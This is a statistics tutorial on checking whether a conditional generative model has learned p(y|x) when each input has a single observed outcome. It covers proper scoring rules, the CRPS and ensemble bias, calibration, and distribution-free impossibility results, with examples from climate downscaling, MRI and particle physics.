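# Checking whether a generative model has learned the full conditional distribution from one true outcome per input

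## What one observed outcome can say about a distribution

A conditional generative model takes an input x and draws random samples of an outcome y that could go with it. For example, a model that sharpens blurred photographs returns a slightly different sharp photograph each time it runs on the same blurred one, because more than one scene could have produced that blur. The model has to learn which outcomes are possible for each x and how probable each of them is. This is the true conditional distribution, p(y|x), and q(y|x) denotes the model's version of it.

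Checking whether the model's distribution q equals the true conditional distribution p is much harder than judging whether a sample looks realistic, mainly because most inputs have only one recorded outcome.

### Three cases

Climate scientists run global models on coarse grids because fine ones take too much computing time. In *EnScale*, Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to fill in the missing detail. It takes a day's coarse map of Europe, with cells roughly 250 km wide, and generates maps of temperature, rain, sunlight and wind over central Europe on a grid of 128 by 128 points. The fine maps in its training data came from regional climate models, which are physical simulations of one area that use the global model's weather at the area's edges. The coarse map does not fully determine the fine one. On two days with similar coarse rainfall, the regional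 models produced considerably different weather. *MERRA-Flow* (2026) describes a similar system for the continental United States, which goes from cells about 25 km wide to cells 3 km wide and generates several fine maps from each coarse one.

In MRI, the input is a set of raw scanner measurements and the outcome is an image of the patient's anatomy. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) use this as an example of an inverse problem in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*. Solving an inverse problem means working back from indirect, partial and noisy measurements to what produced them. Many images fit the same measurements.

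The third case comes from particle physics. A parton is a quark or a gluon, and a detector registers it only as a jet, a narrow spray of other particles. Dumbre and Dube (2026), in *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse*, trained models to predict the jet from the parton. The input describes the parton's momentum, direction and type, and the number of other simultaneous collisions. The outcome is four numbers: how far the jet's momentum and two angles differ from the parton's, and the jet's mass relative to its momentum. They used about 10.8 million parton–jet pairs from simulated collisions in CMS, a detector at CERN.

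Each input in these data sets has one true outcome, for different reasons. A patient has one anatomy, and each regional climate model simulated each day once. A physicist could in principle rerun a collision from the same parton, but the public data set holds one jet for each, and two partons will hardly ever have exactly the same momentum and angle. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) treats this as the normal situation in machine learning, where a given input usually appears at most once, just as a training set is unlikely to contain the same image twice.

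An evaluator can draw as many samples from the model as the computing budget allows, and a set of m samples for the same input is called an ensemble. *MIRA* (Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues, 2026) formally states the resulting mismatch between q and p. For any region of possible outcomes, the fraction of the ensemble inside it estimates the probability that q gives to the region. There is only one draw from p, which is either inside the region or outside it, so no one can estimate the region's probability under p from that draw.

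### Why training works anyway

A model can learn a distribution from data too sparse to check it against, but only with a suitable training objective. The textbook chapter *Conditional Generative Models* gives the example of colouring a black-and-white photograph of a shirt that comes in either teal or pink. A network that outputs one colour and is trained to minimise squared error does best, over many such shirts, by predicting the average of the two colours, which is grey, even though none of the shirts are grey. For the same reason, as *MERRA-Flow* notes, networks of this kind return a smooth average map wherever several fine-scale outcomes are possible.

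Generative models use objectives that reward the whole distribution. Let L(q(·|x), y) be the penalty for predicting the distribution q(·|x) when the outcome turns out to be y. Training minimises the average penalty over all the pairs in the data, and with enough pairs that average approaches

E over x of [ E over y drawn from p(y|x) of L(q(·|x), y) ].

The inner expectation is taken at one input x at a time. If L is a proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty whose expected value is lowest for the true distribution, then q = p minimises the inner expectation at every x, and therefore the total. Training doesn't require two outcomes for the same x, because the loss on a single y is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the inner expectation. The noise averages out over many inputs, provided that the network produces similar distributions for similar inputs.

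Diffusion models can also learn the full conditional distribution from one outcome per input, though the reason is less obvious. They learn to turn noise into data step by step, which requires the gradient of the log-density of the noised outcomes given x. This gradient is unknown, but we can calculate the gradient for one particular outcome after adding a known amount of noise to it. *Conditional Image Generation with Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Batzolis, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2021) proves that fitting a network to this second gradient by least squares has the same minimiser as fitting it to the first. This is because least squares returns an average, and the average of the single-outcome gradients, over all the outcomes that could have produced a noisy point, is exactly the gradient required for generation.

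These results assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. With finitely many pairs, the exact minimiser is a bad model. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that it reproduces the empirical distribution of the training data, so at a training input it produces only the one recorded outcome. Real networks stop short of this because they have limited capacity and training ends early, but the theory does not determine where they stop. Remy and colleagues add that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, and that if no setting of the network's weights gives p, the guarantee does not determine which approximation training produces. A sound objective is therefore a reason to hope that q is close to p, but this still has to be checked.

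### Two models and one outcome

Suppose that for some input, model A predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), while model B predicts N(0,4), with the same mean and twice the standard deviation. The true outcome is 0.5. The density each model gave to that value is

- model A: (1/√(2π)) · exp(−0.5²/2) ≈ 0.352
- model B: (1/(2√(2π))) · exp(−0.5²/8) ≈ 0.193

The ratio is about 1.8 in favour of A. Starting from even odds, that raises the probability of A to about 65%, which is not decisive. The value 0.5 is also unsurprising under either model, since it lies at the 69th percentile of A's distribution and the 60th of B's.

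A single outcome can also favour the wrong distribution. The two densities cross at about ±1.36, and any outcome closer to zero favours A. If B is correct, an outcome still falls in that central range, and so counts as evidence for A, about 50% of the time.

If someone now proposed a model C that predicted N(0.5, 0.01), it would give the outcome a density of about 3.99, more than eleven times A's. The density at a single outcome is always highest for a spike at that outcome, so the outcome alone gives no reason to believe that the true distribution has any spread.

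If A and B make these two predictions at twenty inputs, and A is right at all of them, the expected log-ratio in A's favour adds up to about 6.4, or odds of roughly 580 to 1. But suppose the truth is N(0,1) at half of the inputs and N(0,4) at the other half, and an evaluator can't tell which half is which. The average log-ratio over the whole collection of inputs then favours B by about 0.24 per input, even though each model is exactly right at half of them.

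### Right on average and right at each input

Forecasters have a vocabulary for this distinction. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define calibration as the statistical agreement between the predicted distributions and the observations. In its weak form, average calibration, stated probabilities match observed frequencies over all inputs taken together: of the events to which the model gives a 90% chance, 90% happen. The strong form, calibration at each input, requires the probabilities to be right for every x separately. If that holds for every region of possible outcomes, then q equals p, as Remy and colleagues point out. It is the property one wants, and it is the one that a single outcome per input cannot confirm directly. (There are formal proofs that without further assumptions no test can do so.)

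*On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a forecaster who ignores the weather and announces a 50% chance of rain every morning, in a place where it rains on half of all days. His forecasts are calibrated on average, but they are nearly worthless if it rains every other day, because yesterday's weather would then predict today's.

The same thing happens with continuous outcomes, as an example from Gneiting and colleagues shows. The input x is drawn from N(0,1), and the true conditional distribution is N(x,1), so the pooled distribution of outcomes over all inputs is N(0,2). A model that samples from this pooled distribution for every input is input-blind, or climatological in forecasters' terminology. Its central 90% interval always runs from −2.33 to 2.33. The true outcome falls inside with probability 98% when x is 0 and 63% when x is 2. Coverage over all inputs is exactly 90%, because the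 interval is too wide for x near 0 and badly placed for x far from 0, and the two errors cancel.

The input-blind model is less sharp than the true conditional distribution. Sharpness measures how concentrated the predicted distributions are and does not depend on the observations. In the example, the true conditional distribution has a 90% interval 3.29 units wide, compared with 4.65 for the input-blind model. Sharpness alone does not make a model good, because a model that always predicts a narrow range far from the truth is also very sharp.

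### Four ways to be wrong

A model's distribution can have the wrong centre. Its rain maps might be too wet on average for a given coarse map, or its jets too slow for a given parton. If the error has the same sign for every input, it will show up in an average over many inputs. If the model is too wet on some days and too dry on others, the errors can cancel in that average.

A model can have the wrong spread, as the mistaken one of A and B does. A model with too little spread is underdispersed, and the truth falls outside its ensemble too often. Centre and spread can be wrong separately. Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, found that a model can centre its ensemble close to the correct mean and still get the spread wrong. Looking at individual samples doesn't reveal either error. Spitzer, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Forecasting from Coarse Observations*,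 trained two generative models to forecast a turbulent flow and drew 10,000 samples from each for one starting state. The individual samples looked plausible, but their mean was washed out and their standard deviation was nearly uniform across the map, whereas the true standard deviation varied strongly from place to place.

When the outcome has many components, such as pixels or grid cells, a model can get the distribution of each one (its single-coordinate distribution) right and still get the dependence between them wrong. For example, suppose rainfall in two neighbouring cells is rescaled so that each follows N(0,1), with a true correlation of 0.9. A model that draws the two cells independently has both single-coordinate distributions exactly right, but it gives a 25% chance that both cells are wetter than their median, when the true chance is about 43%. This difference matters for flood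 planning. In the shirt example, the same error produces a shirt that switches between teal and pink from one patch to the next.

Finally, a model can ignore some or all of the input. It may use the season but not the day's pressure pattern, or a parton's momentum but not its type. In the extreme case, an input-blind model draws its samples from the same pooled distribution of real outcomes for every input. That is its only flaw, and evaluators can easily miss it because the samples are realistic, the dependence between their components is correct for outcomes as a whole, and the model is calibrated on average.

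### Three ways round the problem

The usual response is to average over inputs. Thorarinsdottir (2021) notes in the lecture slides *Forecast evaluation I* that one forecast and one observation cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, but a long run of such pairs can expose a miscalibrated one. Meteorologists have worked this way for decades, either averaging a penalty such as the CRPS, a proper scoring rule for one real-valued quantity, or counting where the truth ranks within each ensemble and plotting a rank histogram. But errors of opposite sign at different inputs may cancel, as the half-and-half example showed.

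Another response is to borrow outcomes from similar inputs. For each test parton, Dumbre and Dube found between 5 and 100 of its nearest neighbours of the same type in the training data and treated their jets as repeated draws for that one parton. Schillinger and colleagues did much the same with weather, taking the five days with the most similar coarse maps and using the fine maps from those days as an ensemble. How well this works depends on how near the neighbours are. Dumbre and Dube had millions of partons and only a few numbers to match on, and the number of neighbours hardly affected their scores. Whole weather maps can differ in far more ways, and Schillinger and colleagues expected their borrowed ensembles to do worse than the true conditional distribution because there were too few close matches. The method assumes that p(y|x) changes slowly with x, which may not be true of a chaotic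 system.

The remaining option is to find or build cases where the truth is known or repeated. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) uses a problem small enough to solve exactly. A hidden number is drawn from a uniform distribution and squared, noise is added, and the model must recover the number from the result. Squaring removes the sign, so for most inputs the correct distribution has one peak among the positive numbers and another among the negative ones, and Bayes' rule gives its exact shape. For harder problems, Yao and colleagues computed reference distributions by slow but dependable methods. For one problem, they drew a large pool of candidate solutions, simulated the measurements each would have produced, and kept and weighted the candidates whose measurements matched. Spitzer and colleagues held a coarse starting state fixed, filled in the unseen fine detail in many different ways,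 and ran a physical simulator forward from each version. This produced thousands of true outcomes for one input. All of these methods require a formula or simulator that can be treated as the truth, and neither exists for recorded weather.

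## What cannot be tested without assumptions

### What unlimited data would settle

A single outcome reveals little about p(y|x) at its own input, but the whole collection of pairs determines p(y|x) almost everywhere. Suppose an evaluator draws one model sample for each held-out input, then compares the pairs (x, model sample) with the pairs (x, true outcome). If f(x) is the density of the inputs, the two kinds of pair have joint densities

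f(x) · q(y|x) and f(x) · p(y|x).

If these are equal, dividing both by f(x) gives q(y|x) = p(y|x) wherever f(x) is above zero. So if the joint distributions match, the conditional distributions match for almost every x, meaning that any exceptions have total probability zero.

The argument requires the inputs to have the same distribution in both sets of pairs. Joint distributions can differ merely because the inputs do (*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, 2026). Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, correct for this by weighting the pairs by the ratio of the two input densities.

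The pairs matter because the input-blind model's samples, taken without their inputs, match the pooled outcomes perfectly. But in the earlier example, where the true conditional distribution is N(x,1), the correlation with the input is about 0.71 for the true outcome and zero for the model's sample.

*Learning a 1-layer conditional generative model in total variation* (Jalal, Kang et al., 2023) defines success in exactly these terms. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. When two joint distributions have the same input distribution, the total variation between them equals the average, over inputs, of the total variation between q(y|x) and p(y|x). If the joint distance is 0.01, the conditional distance exceeds 0.1 for at most 10% of inputs.

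So one outcome per input is enough in principle. But an evaluator has only a finite sample from the joint distribution, and no finite sample is large enough for every p.

### A coin or a rule

In two hypothetical worlds, x is a number between 0 and 1 and y is either 0 or 1. In the coin-flip world, a new fair coin flip determines y for each observation, regardless of x. In the fixed-rule world, the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into K tiny cells of equal width. A single coin flip for each cell fixed its y in advance, so every x in that cell always gives the same y.

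A model that predicts a 50% chance of each outcome at every input is exactly right in the coin-flip world. In the fixed-rule world, the correct probability is always 0 or 1, so the model's predicted probability is off by 0.5 at every input.

Now suppose the evaluator has 10,000 pairs and K is a trillion. There are about 50 million ways to choose two of the inputs, and any two fall in the same cell with probability one in a trillion, so the chance that some cell contains more than one input is about 0.005%. If no cell does, each outcome comes from its own coin. Every sequence of zeros and ones is then equally likely, as in the coin-flip world, even though these coins were flipped in advance.

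Any procedure that approves the model 95% of the time in the coin-flip world also approves it 95% of the time in the fixed-rule world, within 0.005 percentage points, when averaged over all possible rules. So under some rules, it approves a badly wrong model about 95% of the time. Drawing more samples from the model doesn't help, because the model is the same in both worlds.

A pseudorandom number generator is a real rule of this kind. The seed completely determines the output, yet the first bits produced from different seeds look like coin flips. A test that included the generator's code would detect the rule, but it would not work on a different generator.

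This is consistent with the result for unlimited data. If K were fixed at a trillion, a few million inputs would be enough for some to share a cell, and outcomes from the same cell would always agree. But the evaluator does not know K, and for any number of pairs, K could be so large that no two inputs are likely to share a cell. More data would eventually settle the question, but nobody can tell from the data when there is enough.

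Repeated inputs would distinguish the two worlds much sooner. Two outcomes at the same x agree half the time in the coin-flip world and always in the fixed-rule world, so ten such pairs have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all agreeing in the coin-flip world. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found that without assumptions about p, confidence intervals for the average outcome at each input can shrink towards zero width only if the effective number of distinct inputs is smaller than the square of the sample size. Repeated inputs also start to appear at roughly this threshold, for the same reason that a room of 23 people probably contains a shared birthday.

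### How wide the uncertainty stays

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, worked out the limits of inference without assumptions for a yes-or-no outcome. The aim is a confidence interval for the probability that y = 1 at a new input. The interval must be distribution-free, meaning that its guarantee holds for every possible distribution of the data. The guarantee itself is fairly weak, because the interval only has to contain the true probability 90% of the time on average over inputs.

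Barber proved that when no single input value has positive probability, any such interval must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. This is because the data cannot rule out a hidden rule under which the probability at x is 0 or 1. If the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, the interval's average length is at least 0.9, where an interval of length 1 is uninformative. This bound does not depend on the number of observations, but it is much lower when outcomes are nearly certain, falling to 0.05 if the true probability is 0.01 everywhere.

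*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for the median of the outcome at x, which is as hard to determine as the outcome itself. Barber describes a further problem for averages of unbounded outcomes. Suppose one outcome in a million is replaced by one billion. About 99% of samples of 10,000 will contain no replaced outcome, yet the replacement raises the average by about 1,000. Without a limit on how large outcomes can be, a guaranteed interval for the average must have infinite expected length.

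### Coverage at each input

The best-known impossibility theorem concerns prediction sets. A method takes n input-outcome pairs and returns, for a new input x, a set C(x) that should contain the outcome. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over inputs. In its simplest form, it measures a model's errors on held-out pairs, finds the size that about 90% of them stay below, and returns an interval extending that far on either side of each new prediction.

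Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose 95% ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. The stronger guarantee, coverage at each input, is that, for every distribution of the data and almost every x,

P( y is in C(x), given x ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the permitted failure rate. Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Lei and Wasserman, in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), showed that this is unattainable in any useful form. If y can be any real number, a method with this guarantee must return sets of infinite expected length at almost every x that has probability zero of occurring exactly.

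Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof:

1. Pick any input x and any outcome y, however absurd. Alter the true distribution slightly, so that with a tiny probability ε nature returns exactly this pair, and otherwise draws as before.
2. In the altered world, an input exactly equal to x always comes with the outcome y, because the original distribution never produces exactly x. The guarantee covers the altered world too, so C(x) must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
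3. A data set of n pairs includes the planted pair with probability at most nε. The method therefore behaves almost identically in the original world, where C(x) contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
4. Since ε can be as small as we like, the probability is at least 1 − α. This holds for every y.

A method that ignored the data and returned the whole line with probability 1 − α, and the empty set otherwise, would do as well. The theorem also applies when the actual distribution is simple and smooth, so a method that must be valid for every possible p has to give useless answers even in easy cases.

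*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the result from a theorem that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. The theorem applies to any test whose false alarm rate is at most α under every distribution in some class. The test's power against an alternative, which is the rate at which it correctly raises the alarm, is at most α plus the total variation distance between that alternative and the nearest mixture of distributions in the class. For prediction sets, the class contains a distribution that differs from the truth only at x. Training data never land exactly on x, so the distance is zero and the power is at most α. When the outcomes have a limited range, this gives a finite lower bound on the expected length of the prediction set. For example, if rainfall must lie between 0 and 100 mm, a 90% set has an expected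 length of at least 90 mm.

Kraft's theorem also covers the two worlds if the class contains all the fixed rules and "alarm" means approving the 50% model. A test that approves the model at most 5% of the time under every fixed rule will then approve it at most 5.005% of the time in the coin-flip world, where the model is exactly right.

The prediction-set theorem also restricts checks of generative models. Suppose a check approves a model's 90% region at x at most 5% of the time whenever the region covers less than 90%, whatever p is. A forecaster could then use the model's region when the check approves it and the whole line otherwise, which would give at least 90% coverage at every input for every p. By the theorem, the forecaster's set must contain any given y at least 90% of the time, including a y far outside the model's region. The set contains such a y only when the check rejects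 the region, so the check must reject even a perfect model at least 90% of the time.

Weaker guarantees are possible, but requiring coverage only within large groups gains little. Barber and colleagues considered 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A forecaster can achieve this crudely by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method does essentially better.

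Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if a limited number of groups is chosen in advance, computing the error margin separately within each group guarantees coverage in each one. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists related options, such as requiring coverage errors to cancel after weighting by a chosen function of the input. But each group needs enough data. When groups are defined by which entries of a record are missing, for example, twenty entries allow over a million patterns. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) studied such groups in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* and proved that a distribution-free method must usually return uninformative sets for patterns that rarely appear in the data.

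### No free lunch when comparing two conditional distributions

A different theorem concerns tests that compare samples directly. We can pool the real and generated pairs and label each pair by its source. The model is right if, once we know the input x, the label gives no further information about the outcome y. Statisticians call this conditional independence of the outcome and the label given the input.

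*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no useful test of conditional independence exists when the input is continuous and nothing else is known. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every distribution with conditional independence, then it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time under every distribution without it. This holds for any sample size and however strong the dependence is.

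Shah and Peters' proof hides one variable inside the input. In the present setting, this could be done by cutting every x off after twelve decimal places and writing a 1 in the thirteenth place if the pair is real and a 2 if it is generated. The input now reveals the label, so the label adds no information and conditional independence holds exactly. Yet no input has moved by more than a trillionth, so an ordinary test gives the same result as before. The test may reject conditional independence on the altered data at most 5% of the time, so it can hardly reject it more often on the original data. Some tests might be sensitive to the thirteenth digit, so Shah and Peters consider many ways to hide the variable and show that, for any given test, at least one of them works.

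Lee and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for testing whether two samples of fixed size have the same conditional distribution. Their proof depends on allowing the two samples to have different input distributions. After the digit trick, real inputs end in 1 and generated inputs end in 2.

An evaluator can rule this out by running the model on the held-out inputs that the true outcomes came with. If q = p, the true outcome and the model sample at each x are interchangeable, and randomly swapping them shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. This gives a test with a controlled false-alarm rate and no assumptions about p. Shah and Peters note a similar exception for conditional independence, which is testable when one of the conditional distributions is known.

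The no-free-lunch theorem is therefore less of an obstacle to evaluating generative models than it first appears. It applies in full when the real and generated samples come from different populations of inputs. When the inputs are the same, failing a test is trustworthy evidence that the model is wrong, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is right, because a fixed rule with enough cells would also pass.

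### What smoothness buys

All these constructions rely on a p(y|x) that changes abruptly between nearly identical inputs. If p(y|x) changes slowly, an evaluator can use outcomes from nearby inputs to estimate p(y|x) with a known error rate.

Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, proved such a rate for quantiles, such as the value that the outcome stays below 90% of the time. They mainly assume that the quantile differs between two inputs by at most a constant L times the distance between them. They also assume that the quantile is bounded and that outcomes near it are not too rare. Their method estimates the quantile at x by taking the quantile of the outcomes of all observations within a distance h of x.

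The error has two parts. Outcomes at a distance of up to h come from slightly different distributions, which shifts the estimate by up to Lh. There is also sampling noise, whose square is proportional to one over the number of neighbours. If the input consists of d numbers, a ball of radius h contains a share of the data proportional to h^d, so the squared error is roughly

L²h² + 1/(n·h^d).

A small h makes the first term small and the second large. For a fixed L, the best h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)), and the typical error then shrinks at the same rate. Liu and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. They also proved that convergence can be arbitrarily slow without the limit on L.

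Because of the exponent, high-dimensional inputs require far more data. The last column below gives n^(−1/(d+2)) for ten million pairs, ignoring constants. A value near 1 means the data have barely reduced the error.

| Numbers in the input (d) | Data needed to halve the error | Error scale with 10 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times as much | 0.005 |
| 4 | 64 times as much | 0.07 |
| 10 | 4,096 times as much | 0.26 |
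| 100 | about 5 × 10³⁰ times as much | 0.85 |

In high dimensions, even an input's nearest neighbours are not close to it. If each input consists of 100 numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, a box that holds a thousandth of the inputs must span 93% of each number's range. The parton–jet data have only a few numbers per input, so they fall in the part of the table where neighbours are close. Weather maps and brain scans have far more dimensions, at least if we count every cell or measurement as a separate one.

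That count may be too pessimistic. Barber notes that when the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the rate may depend on the dimension of that surface. Neighbouring cells of a weather map are strongly related, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the number of cells. Assuming stronger smoothness also improves the rate for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, from n^(−1/(d+2)) to n^(−2/(d+4)). For d = 10 and ten million pairs, that means 0.10 instead of 0.26. Liu and colleagues also reduce L by subtracting a model's prediction of the average and then estimating quantiles of what remains.

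A smoothness assumption can also make conditional independence testable. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) uses it to justify grouping similar inputs into bins and shuffling within each bin. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead assumes monotone relationships. As Tibshirani and colleagues point out, textbook linear regression gives intervals with exact coverage at every x if the outcome is a linear function of the input plus normal noise of constant variance. Jalal and colleagues assume nothing about the inputs, but they do assume that the true conditional distribution comes from a one-layer network.

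None of these assumptions can be fully checked with the same data. In the fixed-rule world, the data look as though they came from the smoothest p possible, a constant 50%. The justification has to come from knowledge of the subject. In MRI, for example, the input contains random measurement noise. Two sets of measurements that differ by much less than the noise could easily have come from the same anatomy, so p(y|x) must be nearly the same for both. This argument doesn't apply to the coarse weather maps that Schillinger and colleagues used, because they come from a simulation and contain no measurement noise. If two similar coarse maps go with very different fine ones, p(y|x) may be wide, or it may be narrow and change quickly with x.

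## Scoring one quantity with the CRPS

An evaluator who is unwilling to assume that p(y|x) is smooth can still compare models by their average penalty on held-out pairs. The simplest case is an outcome that is a single number, such as one day's rainfall in one grid cell. (Images and whole weather maps need other scores.)

Under a proper scoring rule, no distribution has a lower expected penalty than the true one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other distribution ties with the true one. Under a strictly proper rule, the average penalty over all inputs is lowest only if q(y|x) = p(y|x) at almost every x. The input-blind model therefore scores worse than the true conditional distribution whenever the outcome depends on the input.

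### The logarithmic score and the CRPS

The logarithmic score is −log q(y|x), so a model does well if it gave the true outcome a high density. The odds in the earlier comparison of models A and B came from differences in this score. Its expected excess over the score of the true distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

∫ p(y|x) · log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) dy,

which is positive unless q and p are the same. Only the density at the true outcome counts. If that density is very low, the penalty is harsh even when most of the predicted distribution lies close by. There is also a practical difficulty, which is that many generative models supply samples but no density. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, note that the evaluator may then have to approximate one, for example by smoothing the samples into a curve.

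The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids this. Let F(z) be the model's probability that the outcome is at most z, and let 1{y ≤ z} be 1 if the true outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz.

At each threshold z, the model in effect makes a yes-or-no forecast, and the CRPS adds up the squared errors of these forecasts over all thresholds. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the model always returns a single value.

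An equivalent form needs only samples. If X and X' are two independent samples from the model,

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'|.

The two forms agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the interval between them. The expected distance is therefore the integral, over all thresholds z, of the probability that z separates the two numbers. A threshold z separates X from y with probability F(z) if y is above z, and 1 − F(z) if it is not. It separates X from X' with probability 2F(z)(1 − F(z)). Subtracting half of the second probability from the first leaves F(z)² if y is above z and (1 − F(z))² if it is not, which is the integrand of the first form.

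### Why the true distribution scores best

Let G(z) be the true probability, at this input, that the outcome is at most z. The expected squared error at z is then

G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = (F − G)² + G(1 − G).

Integrating over z gives

expected CRPS = ∫ (F − G)² dz + ∫ G(1 − G) dz.

The second term does not depend on the model. The first is the excess over the best possible score, and it is zero only if F = G, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with finite means.

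Averaging over inputs turns the first term into the average of ∫(F − G)² dz over x. The integral is never negative, so errors at different inputs cannot cancel, as they can in a check of average calibration. An evaluator who knew the second term could estimate how far q is from p with one outcome per input, but that term depends on the unknown p(y|x).

### Scoring a small ensemble

Suppose a three-member ensemble predicts 1, 2 and 6 mm of rain, and 3 mm falls.

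1. The members miss the true outcome by 2, 1 and 3 mm, which averages 2 mm.
2. The three pairs of members are 1, 5 and 4 mm apart. Counting each pair in both orders gives a total of 20 mm.
3. The standard estimate divides this total by m² = 9 and halves it, which gives 1.11 mm.
4. The CRPS is 2 − 1.11 = 0.89 mm.

The first form gives the same answer. F is 1/3 from 1 to 2 mm, 2/3 from 2 to 6 mm and 1 after that, so the integral is 1 × (1/3)² + 1 × (2/3)² + 3 × (1/3)² = 0.89.

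This score is correct for a forecast that consists of exactly these three values. It is too high as an estimate of the score of the distribution behind them, because three of the nine ordered pairs match a member with itself, at distance zero. The "fair" version divides by m(m − 1) = 6 instead of 9, which raises the second term to 1.67 mm and lowers the score to 0.33 mm.

The standard estimate exceeds the model's expected CRPS by E|X − X'|/(2m) on average. For a perfect model, this excess is 1/m of the expected CRPS, so the estimate is on average 33% too high with three members, 10% with ten and 2% with fifty. The excess grows with the model's spread, which gives an advantage to models with too little spread. If the truth is N(0,1) and the model predicts N(0,s²), the expected score is best at s = 0.83 with ten members and at s = 0.53 with three. Given enough data, an evaluator using the standard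 estimate with ten members would rank a model with 20% too little spread above the true distribution.

The fair version removes this bias only if the members are independent draws from one distribution, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) points out. Samples from a single generative model for a fixed input usually meet this condition, but other ensembles may not. Practice varies accordingly:

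- *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the fair version because it compares products with different numbers of members.
- *GenCast* (2023), which presents a diffusion model for weather forecasting, uses the standard one. Its comparisons involve existing ensembles of fixed size from physical weather models, and the fair version would score them as if they could grow without limit.
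- *WeatherNext 3* (2026) also keeps the standard version, since its members are not independent draws from one distribution, and notes that the difference is small with about 50 members.

The logarithmic score has a similar problem. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) shows that this score gives larger ensembles systematically better values, and derives a correction.

### What an error in the spread costs

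How much does the CRPS rise if a model's spread is 20% too small? Let the true outcome Y follow N(0,1) while the model predicts N(0,s²). Then X − Y follows N(0, 1 + s²) and X − X' follows N(0, 2s²). The mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v is √(2v/π), so

expected CRPS = √(2(1 + s²)/π) − s/√π.

- For the true distribution, s = 1, this is 1.1284 − 0.5642 = 0.5642.
- For the underdispersed model, s = 0.8, it is 1.0218 − 0.4514 = 0.5704.

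The difference is 0.00625, or 1.1%. This is a small penalty for a model whose 90% intervals contain the true outcome only 81% of the time. The penalty is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the spread, so a spread 10% too small worsens the score by about a quarter of a percent.

Suppose an evaluator could score both distributions on the same independent test cases. From case to case, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.0477. A one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true difference is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, which requires

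n = (2.487 × 0.0477 / 0.00625)² ≈ 360 cases.

The evaluator must score both distributions on the same cases. With separate sets, each would need about 58,000 cases, because the CRPS varies far more from case to case than the difference between the two scores does. The cases must also be independent. Neighbouring grid points on the same day are not, so the 16,384 points in one of Schillinger and colleagues' maps count as far fewer than 16,384 cases.

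The CRPS uses only part of the information that the data contain about the spread. With the logarithmic score, the same comparison needs about 290 cases. A test of whether the outcomes vary more than the model predicts needs only about 60, if the evaluator assumes that the normal shape and the centre are correct.

Errors in opposite directions do not cost the same. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that a distribution too wide by some factor always has a higher expected CRPS than one too narrow by the same factor. For normal distributions, the logarithmic score has the opposite asymmetry. If the truth is N(0,1), the expected excesses are:

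| Model's variance | Excess CRPS | Excess logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true variance | 0.014 | 0.153 |
| Twice the true variance | 0.020 | 0.097 |

Two proper scores can therefore rank the same imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. Buchweitz and colleagues found this in forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, where one team ranked fourth by the logarithmic score and eighth by the CRPS. Teams with wide distributions generally ranked at least as high by the logarithmic score as by the CRPS.

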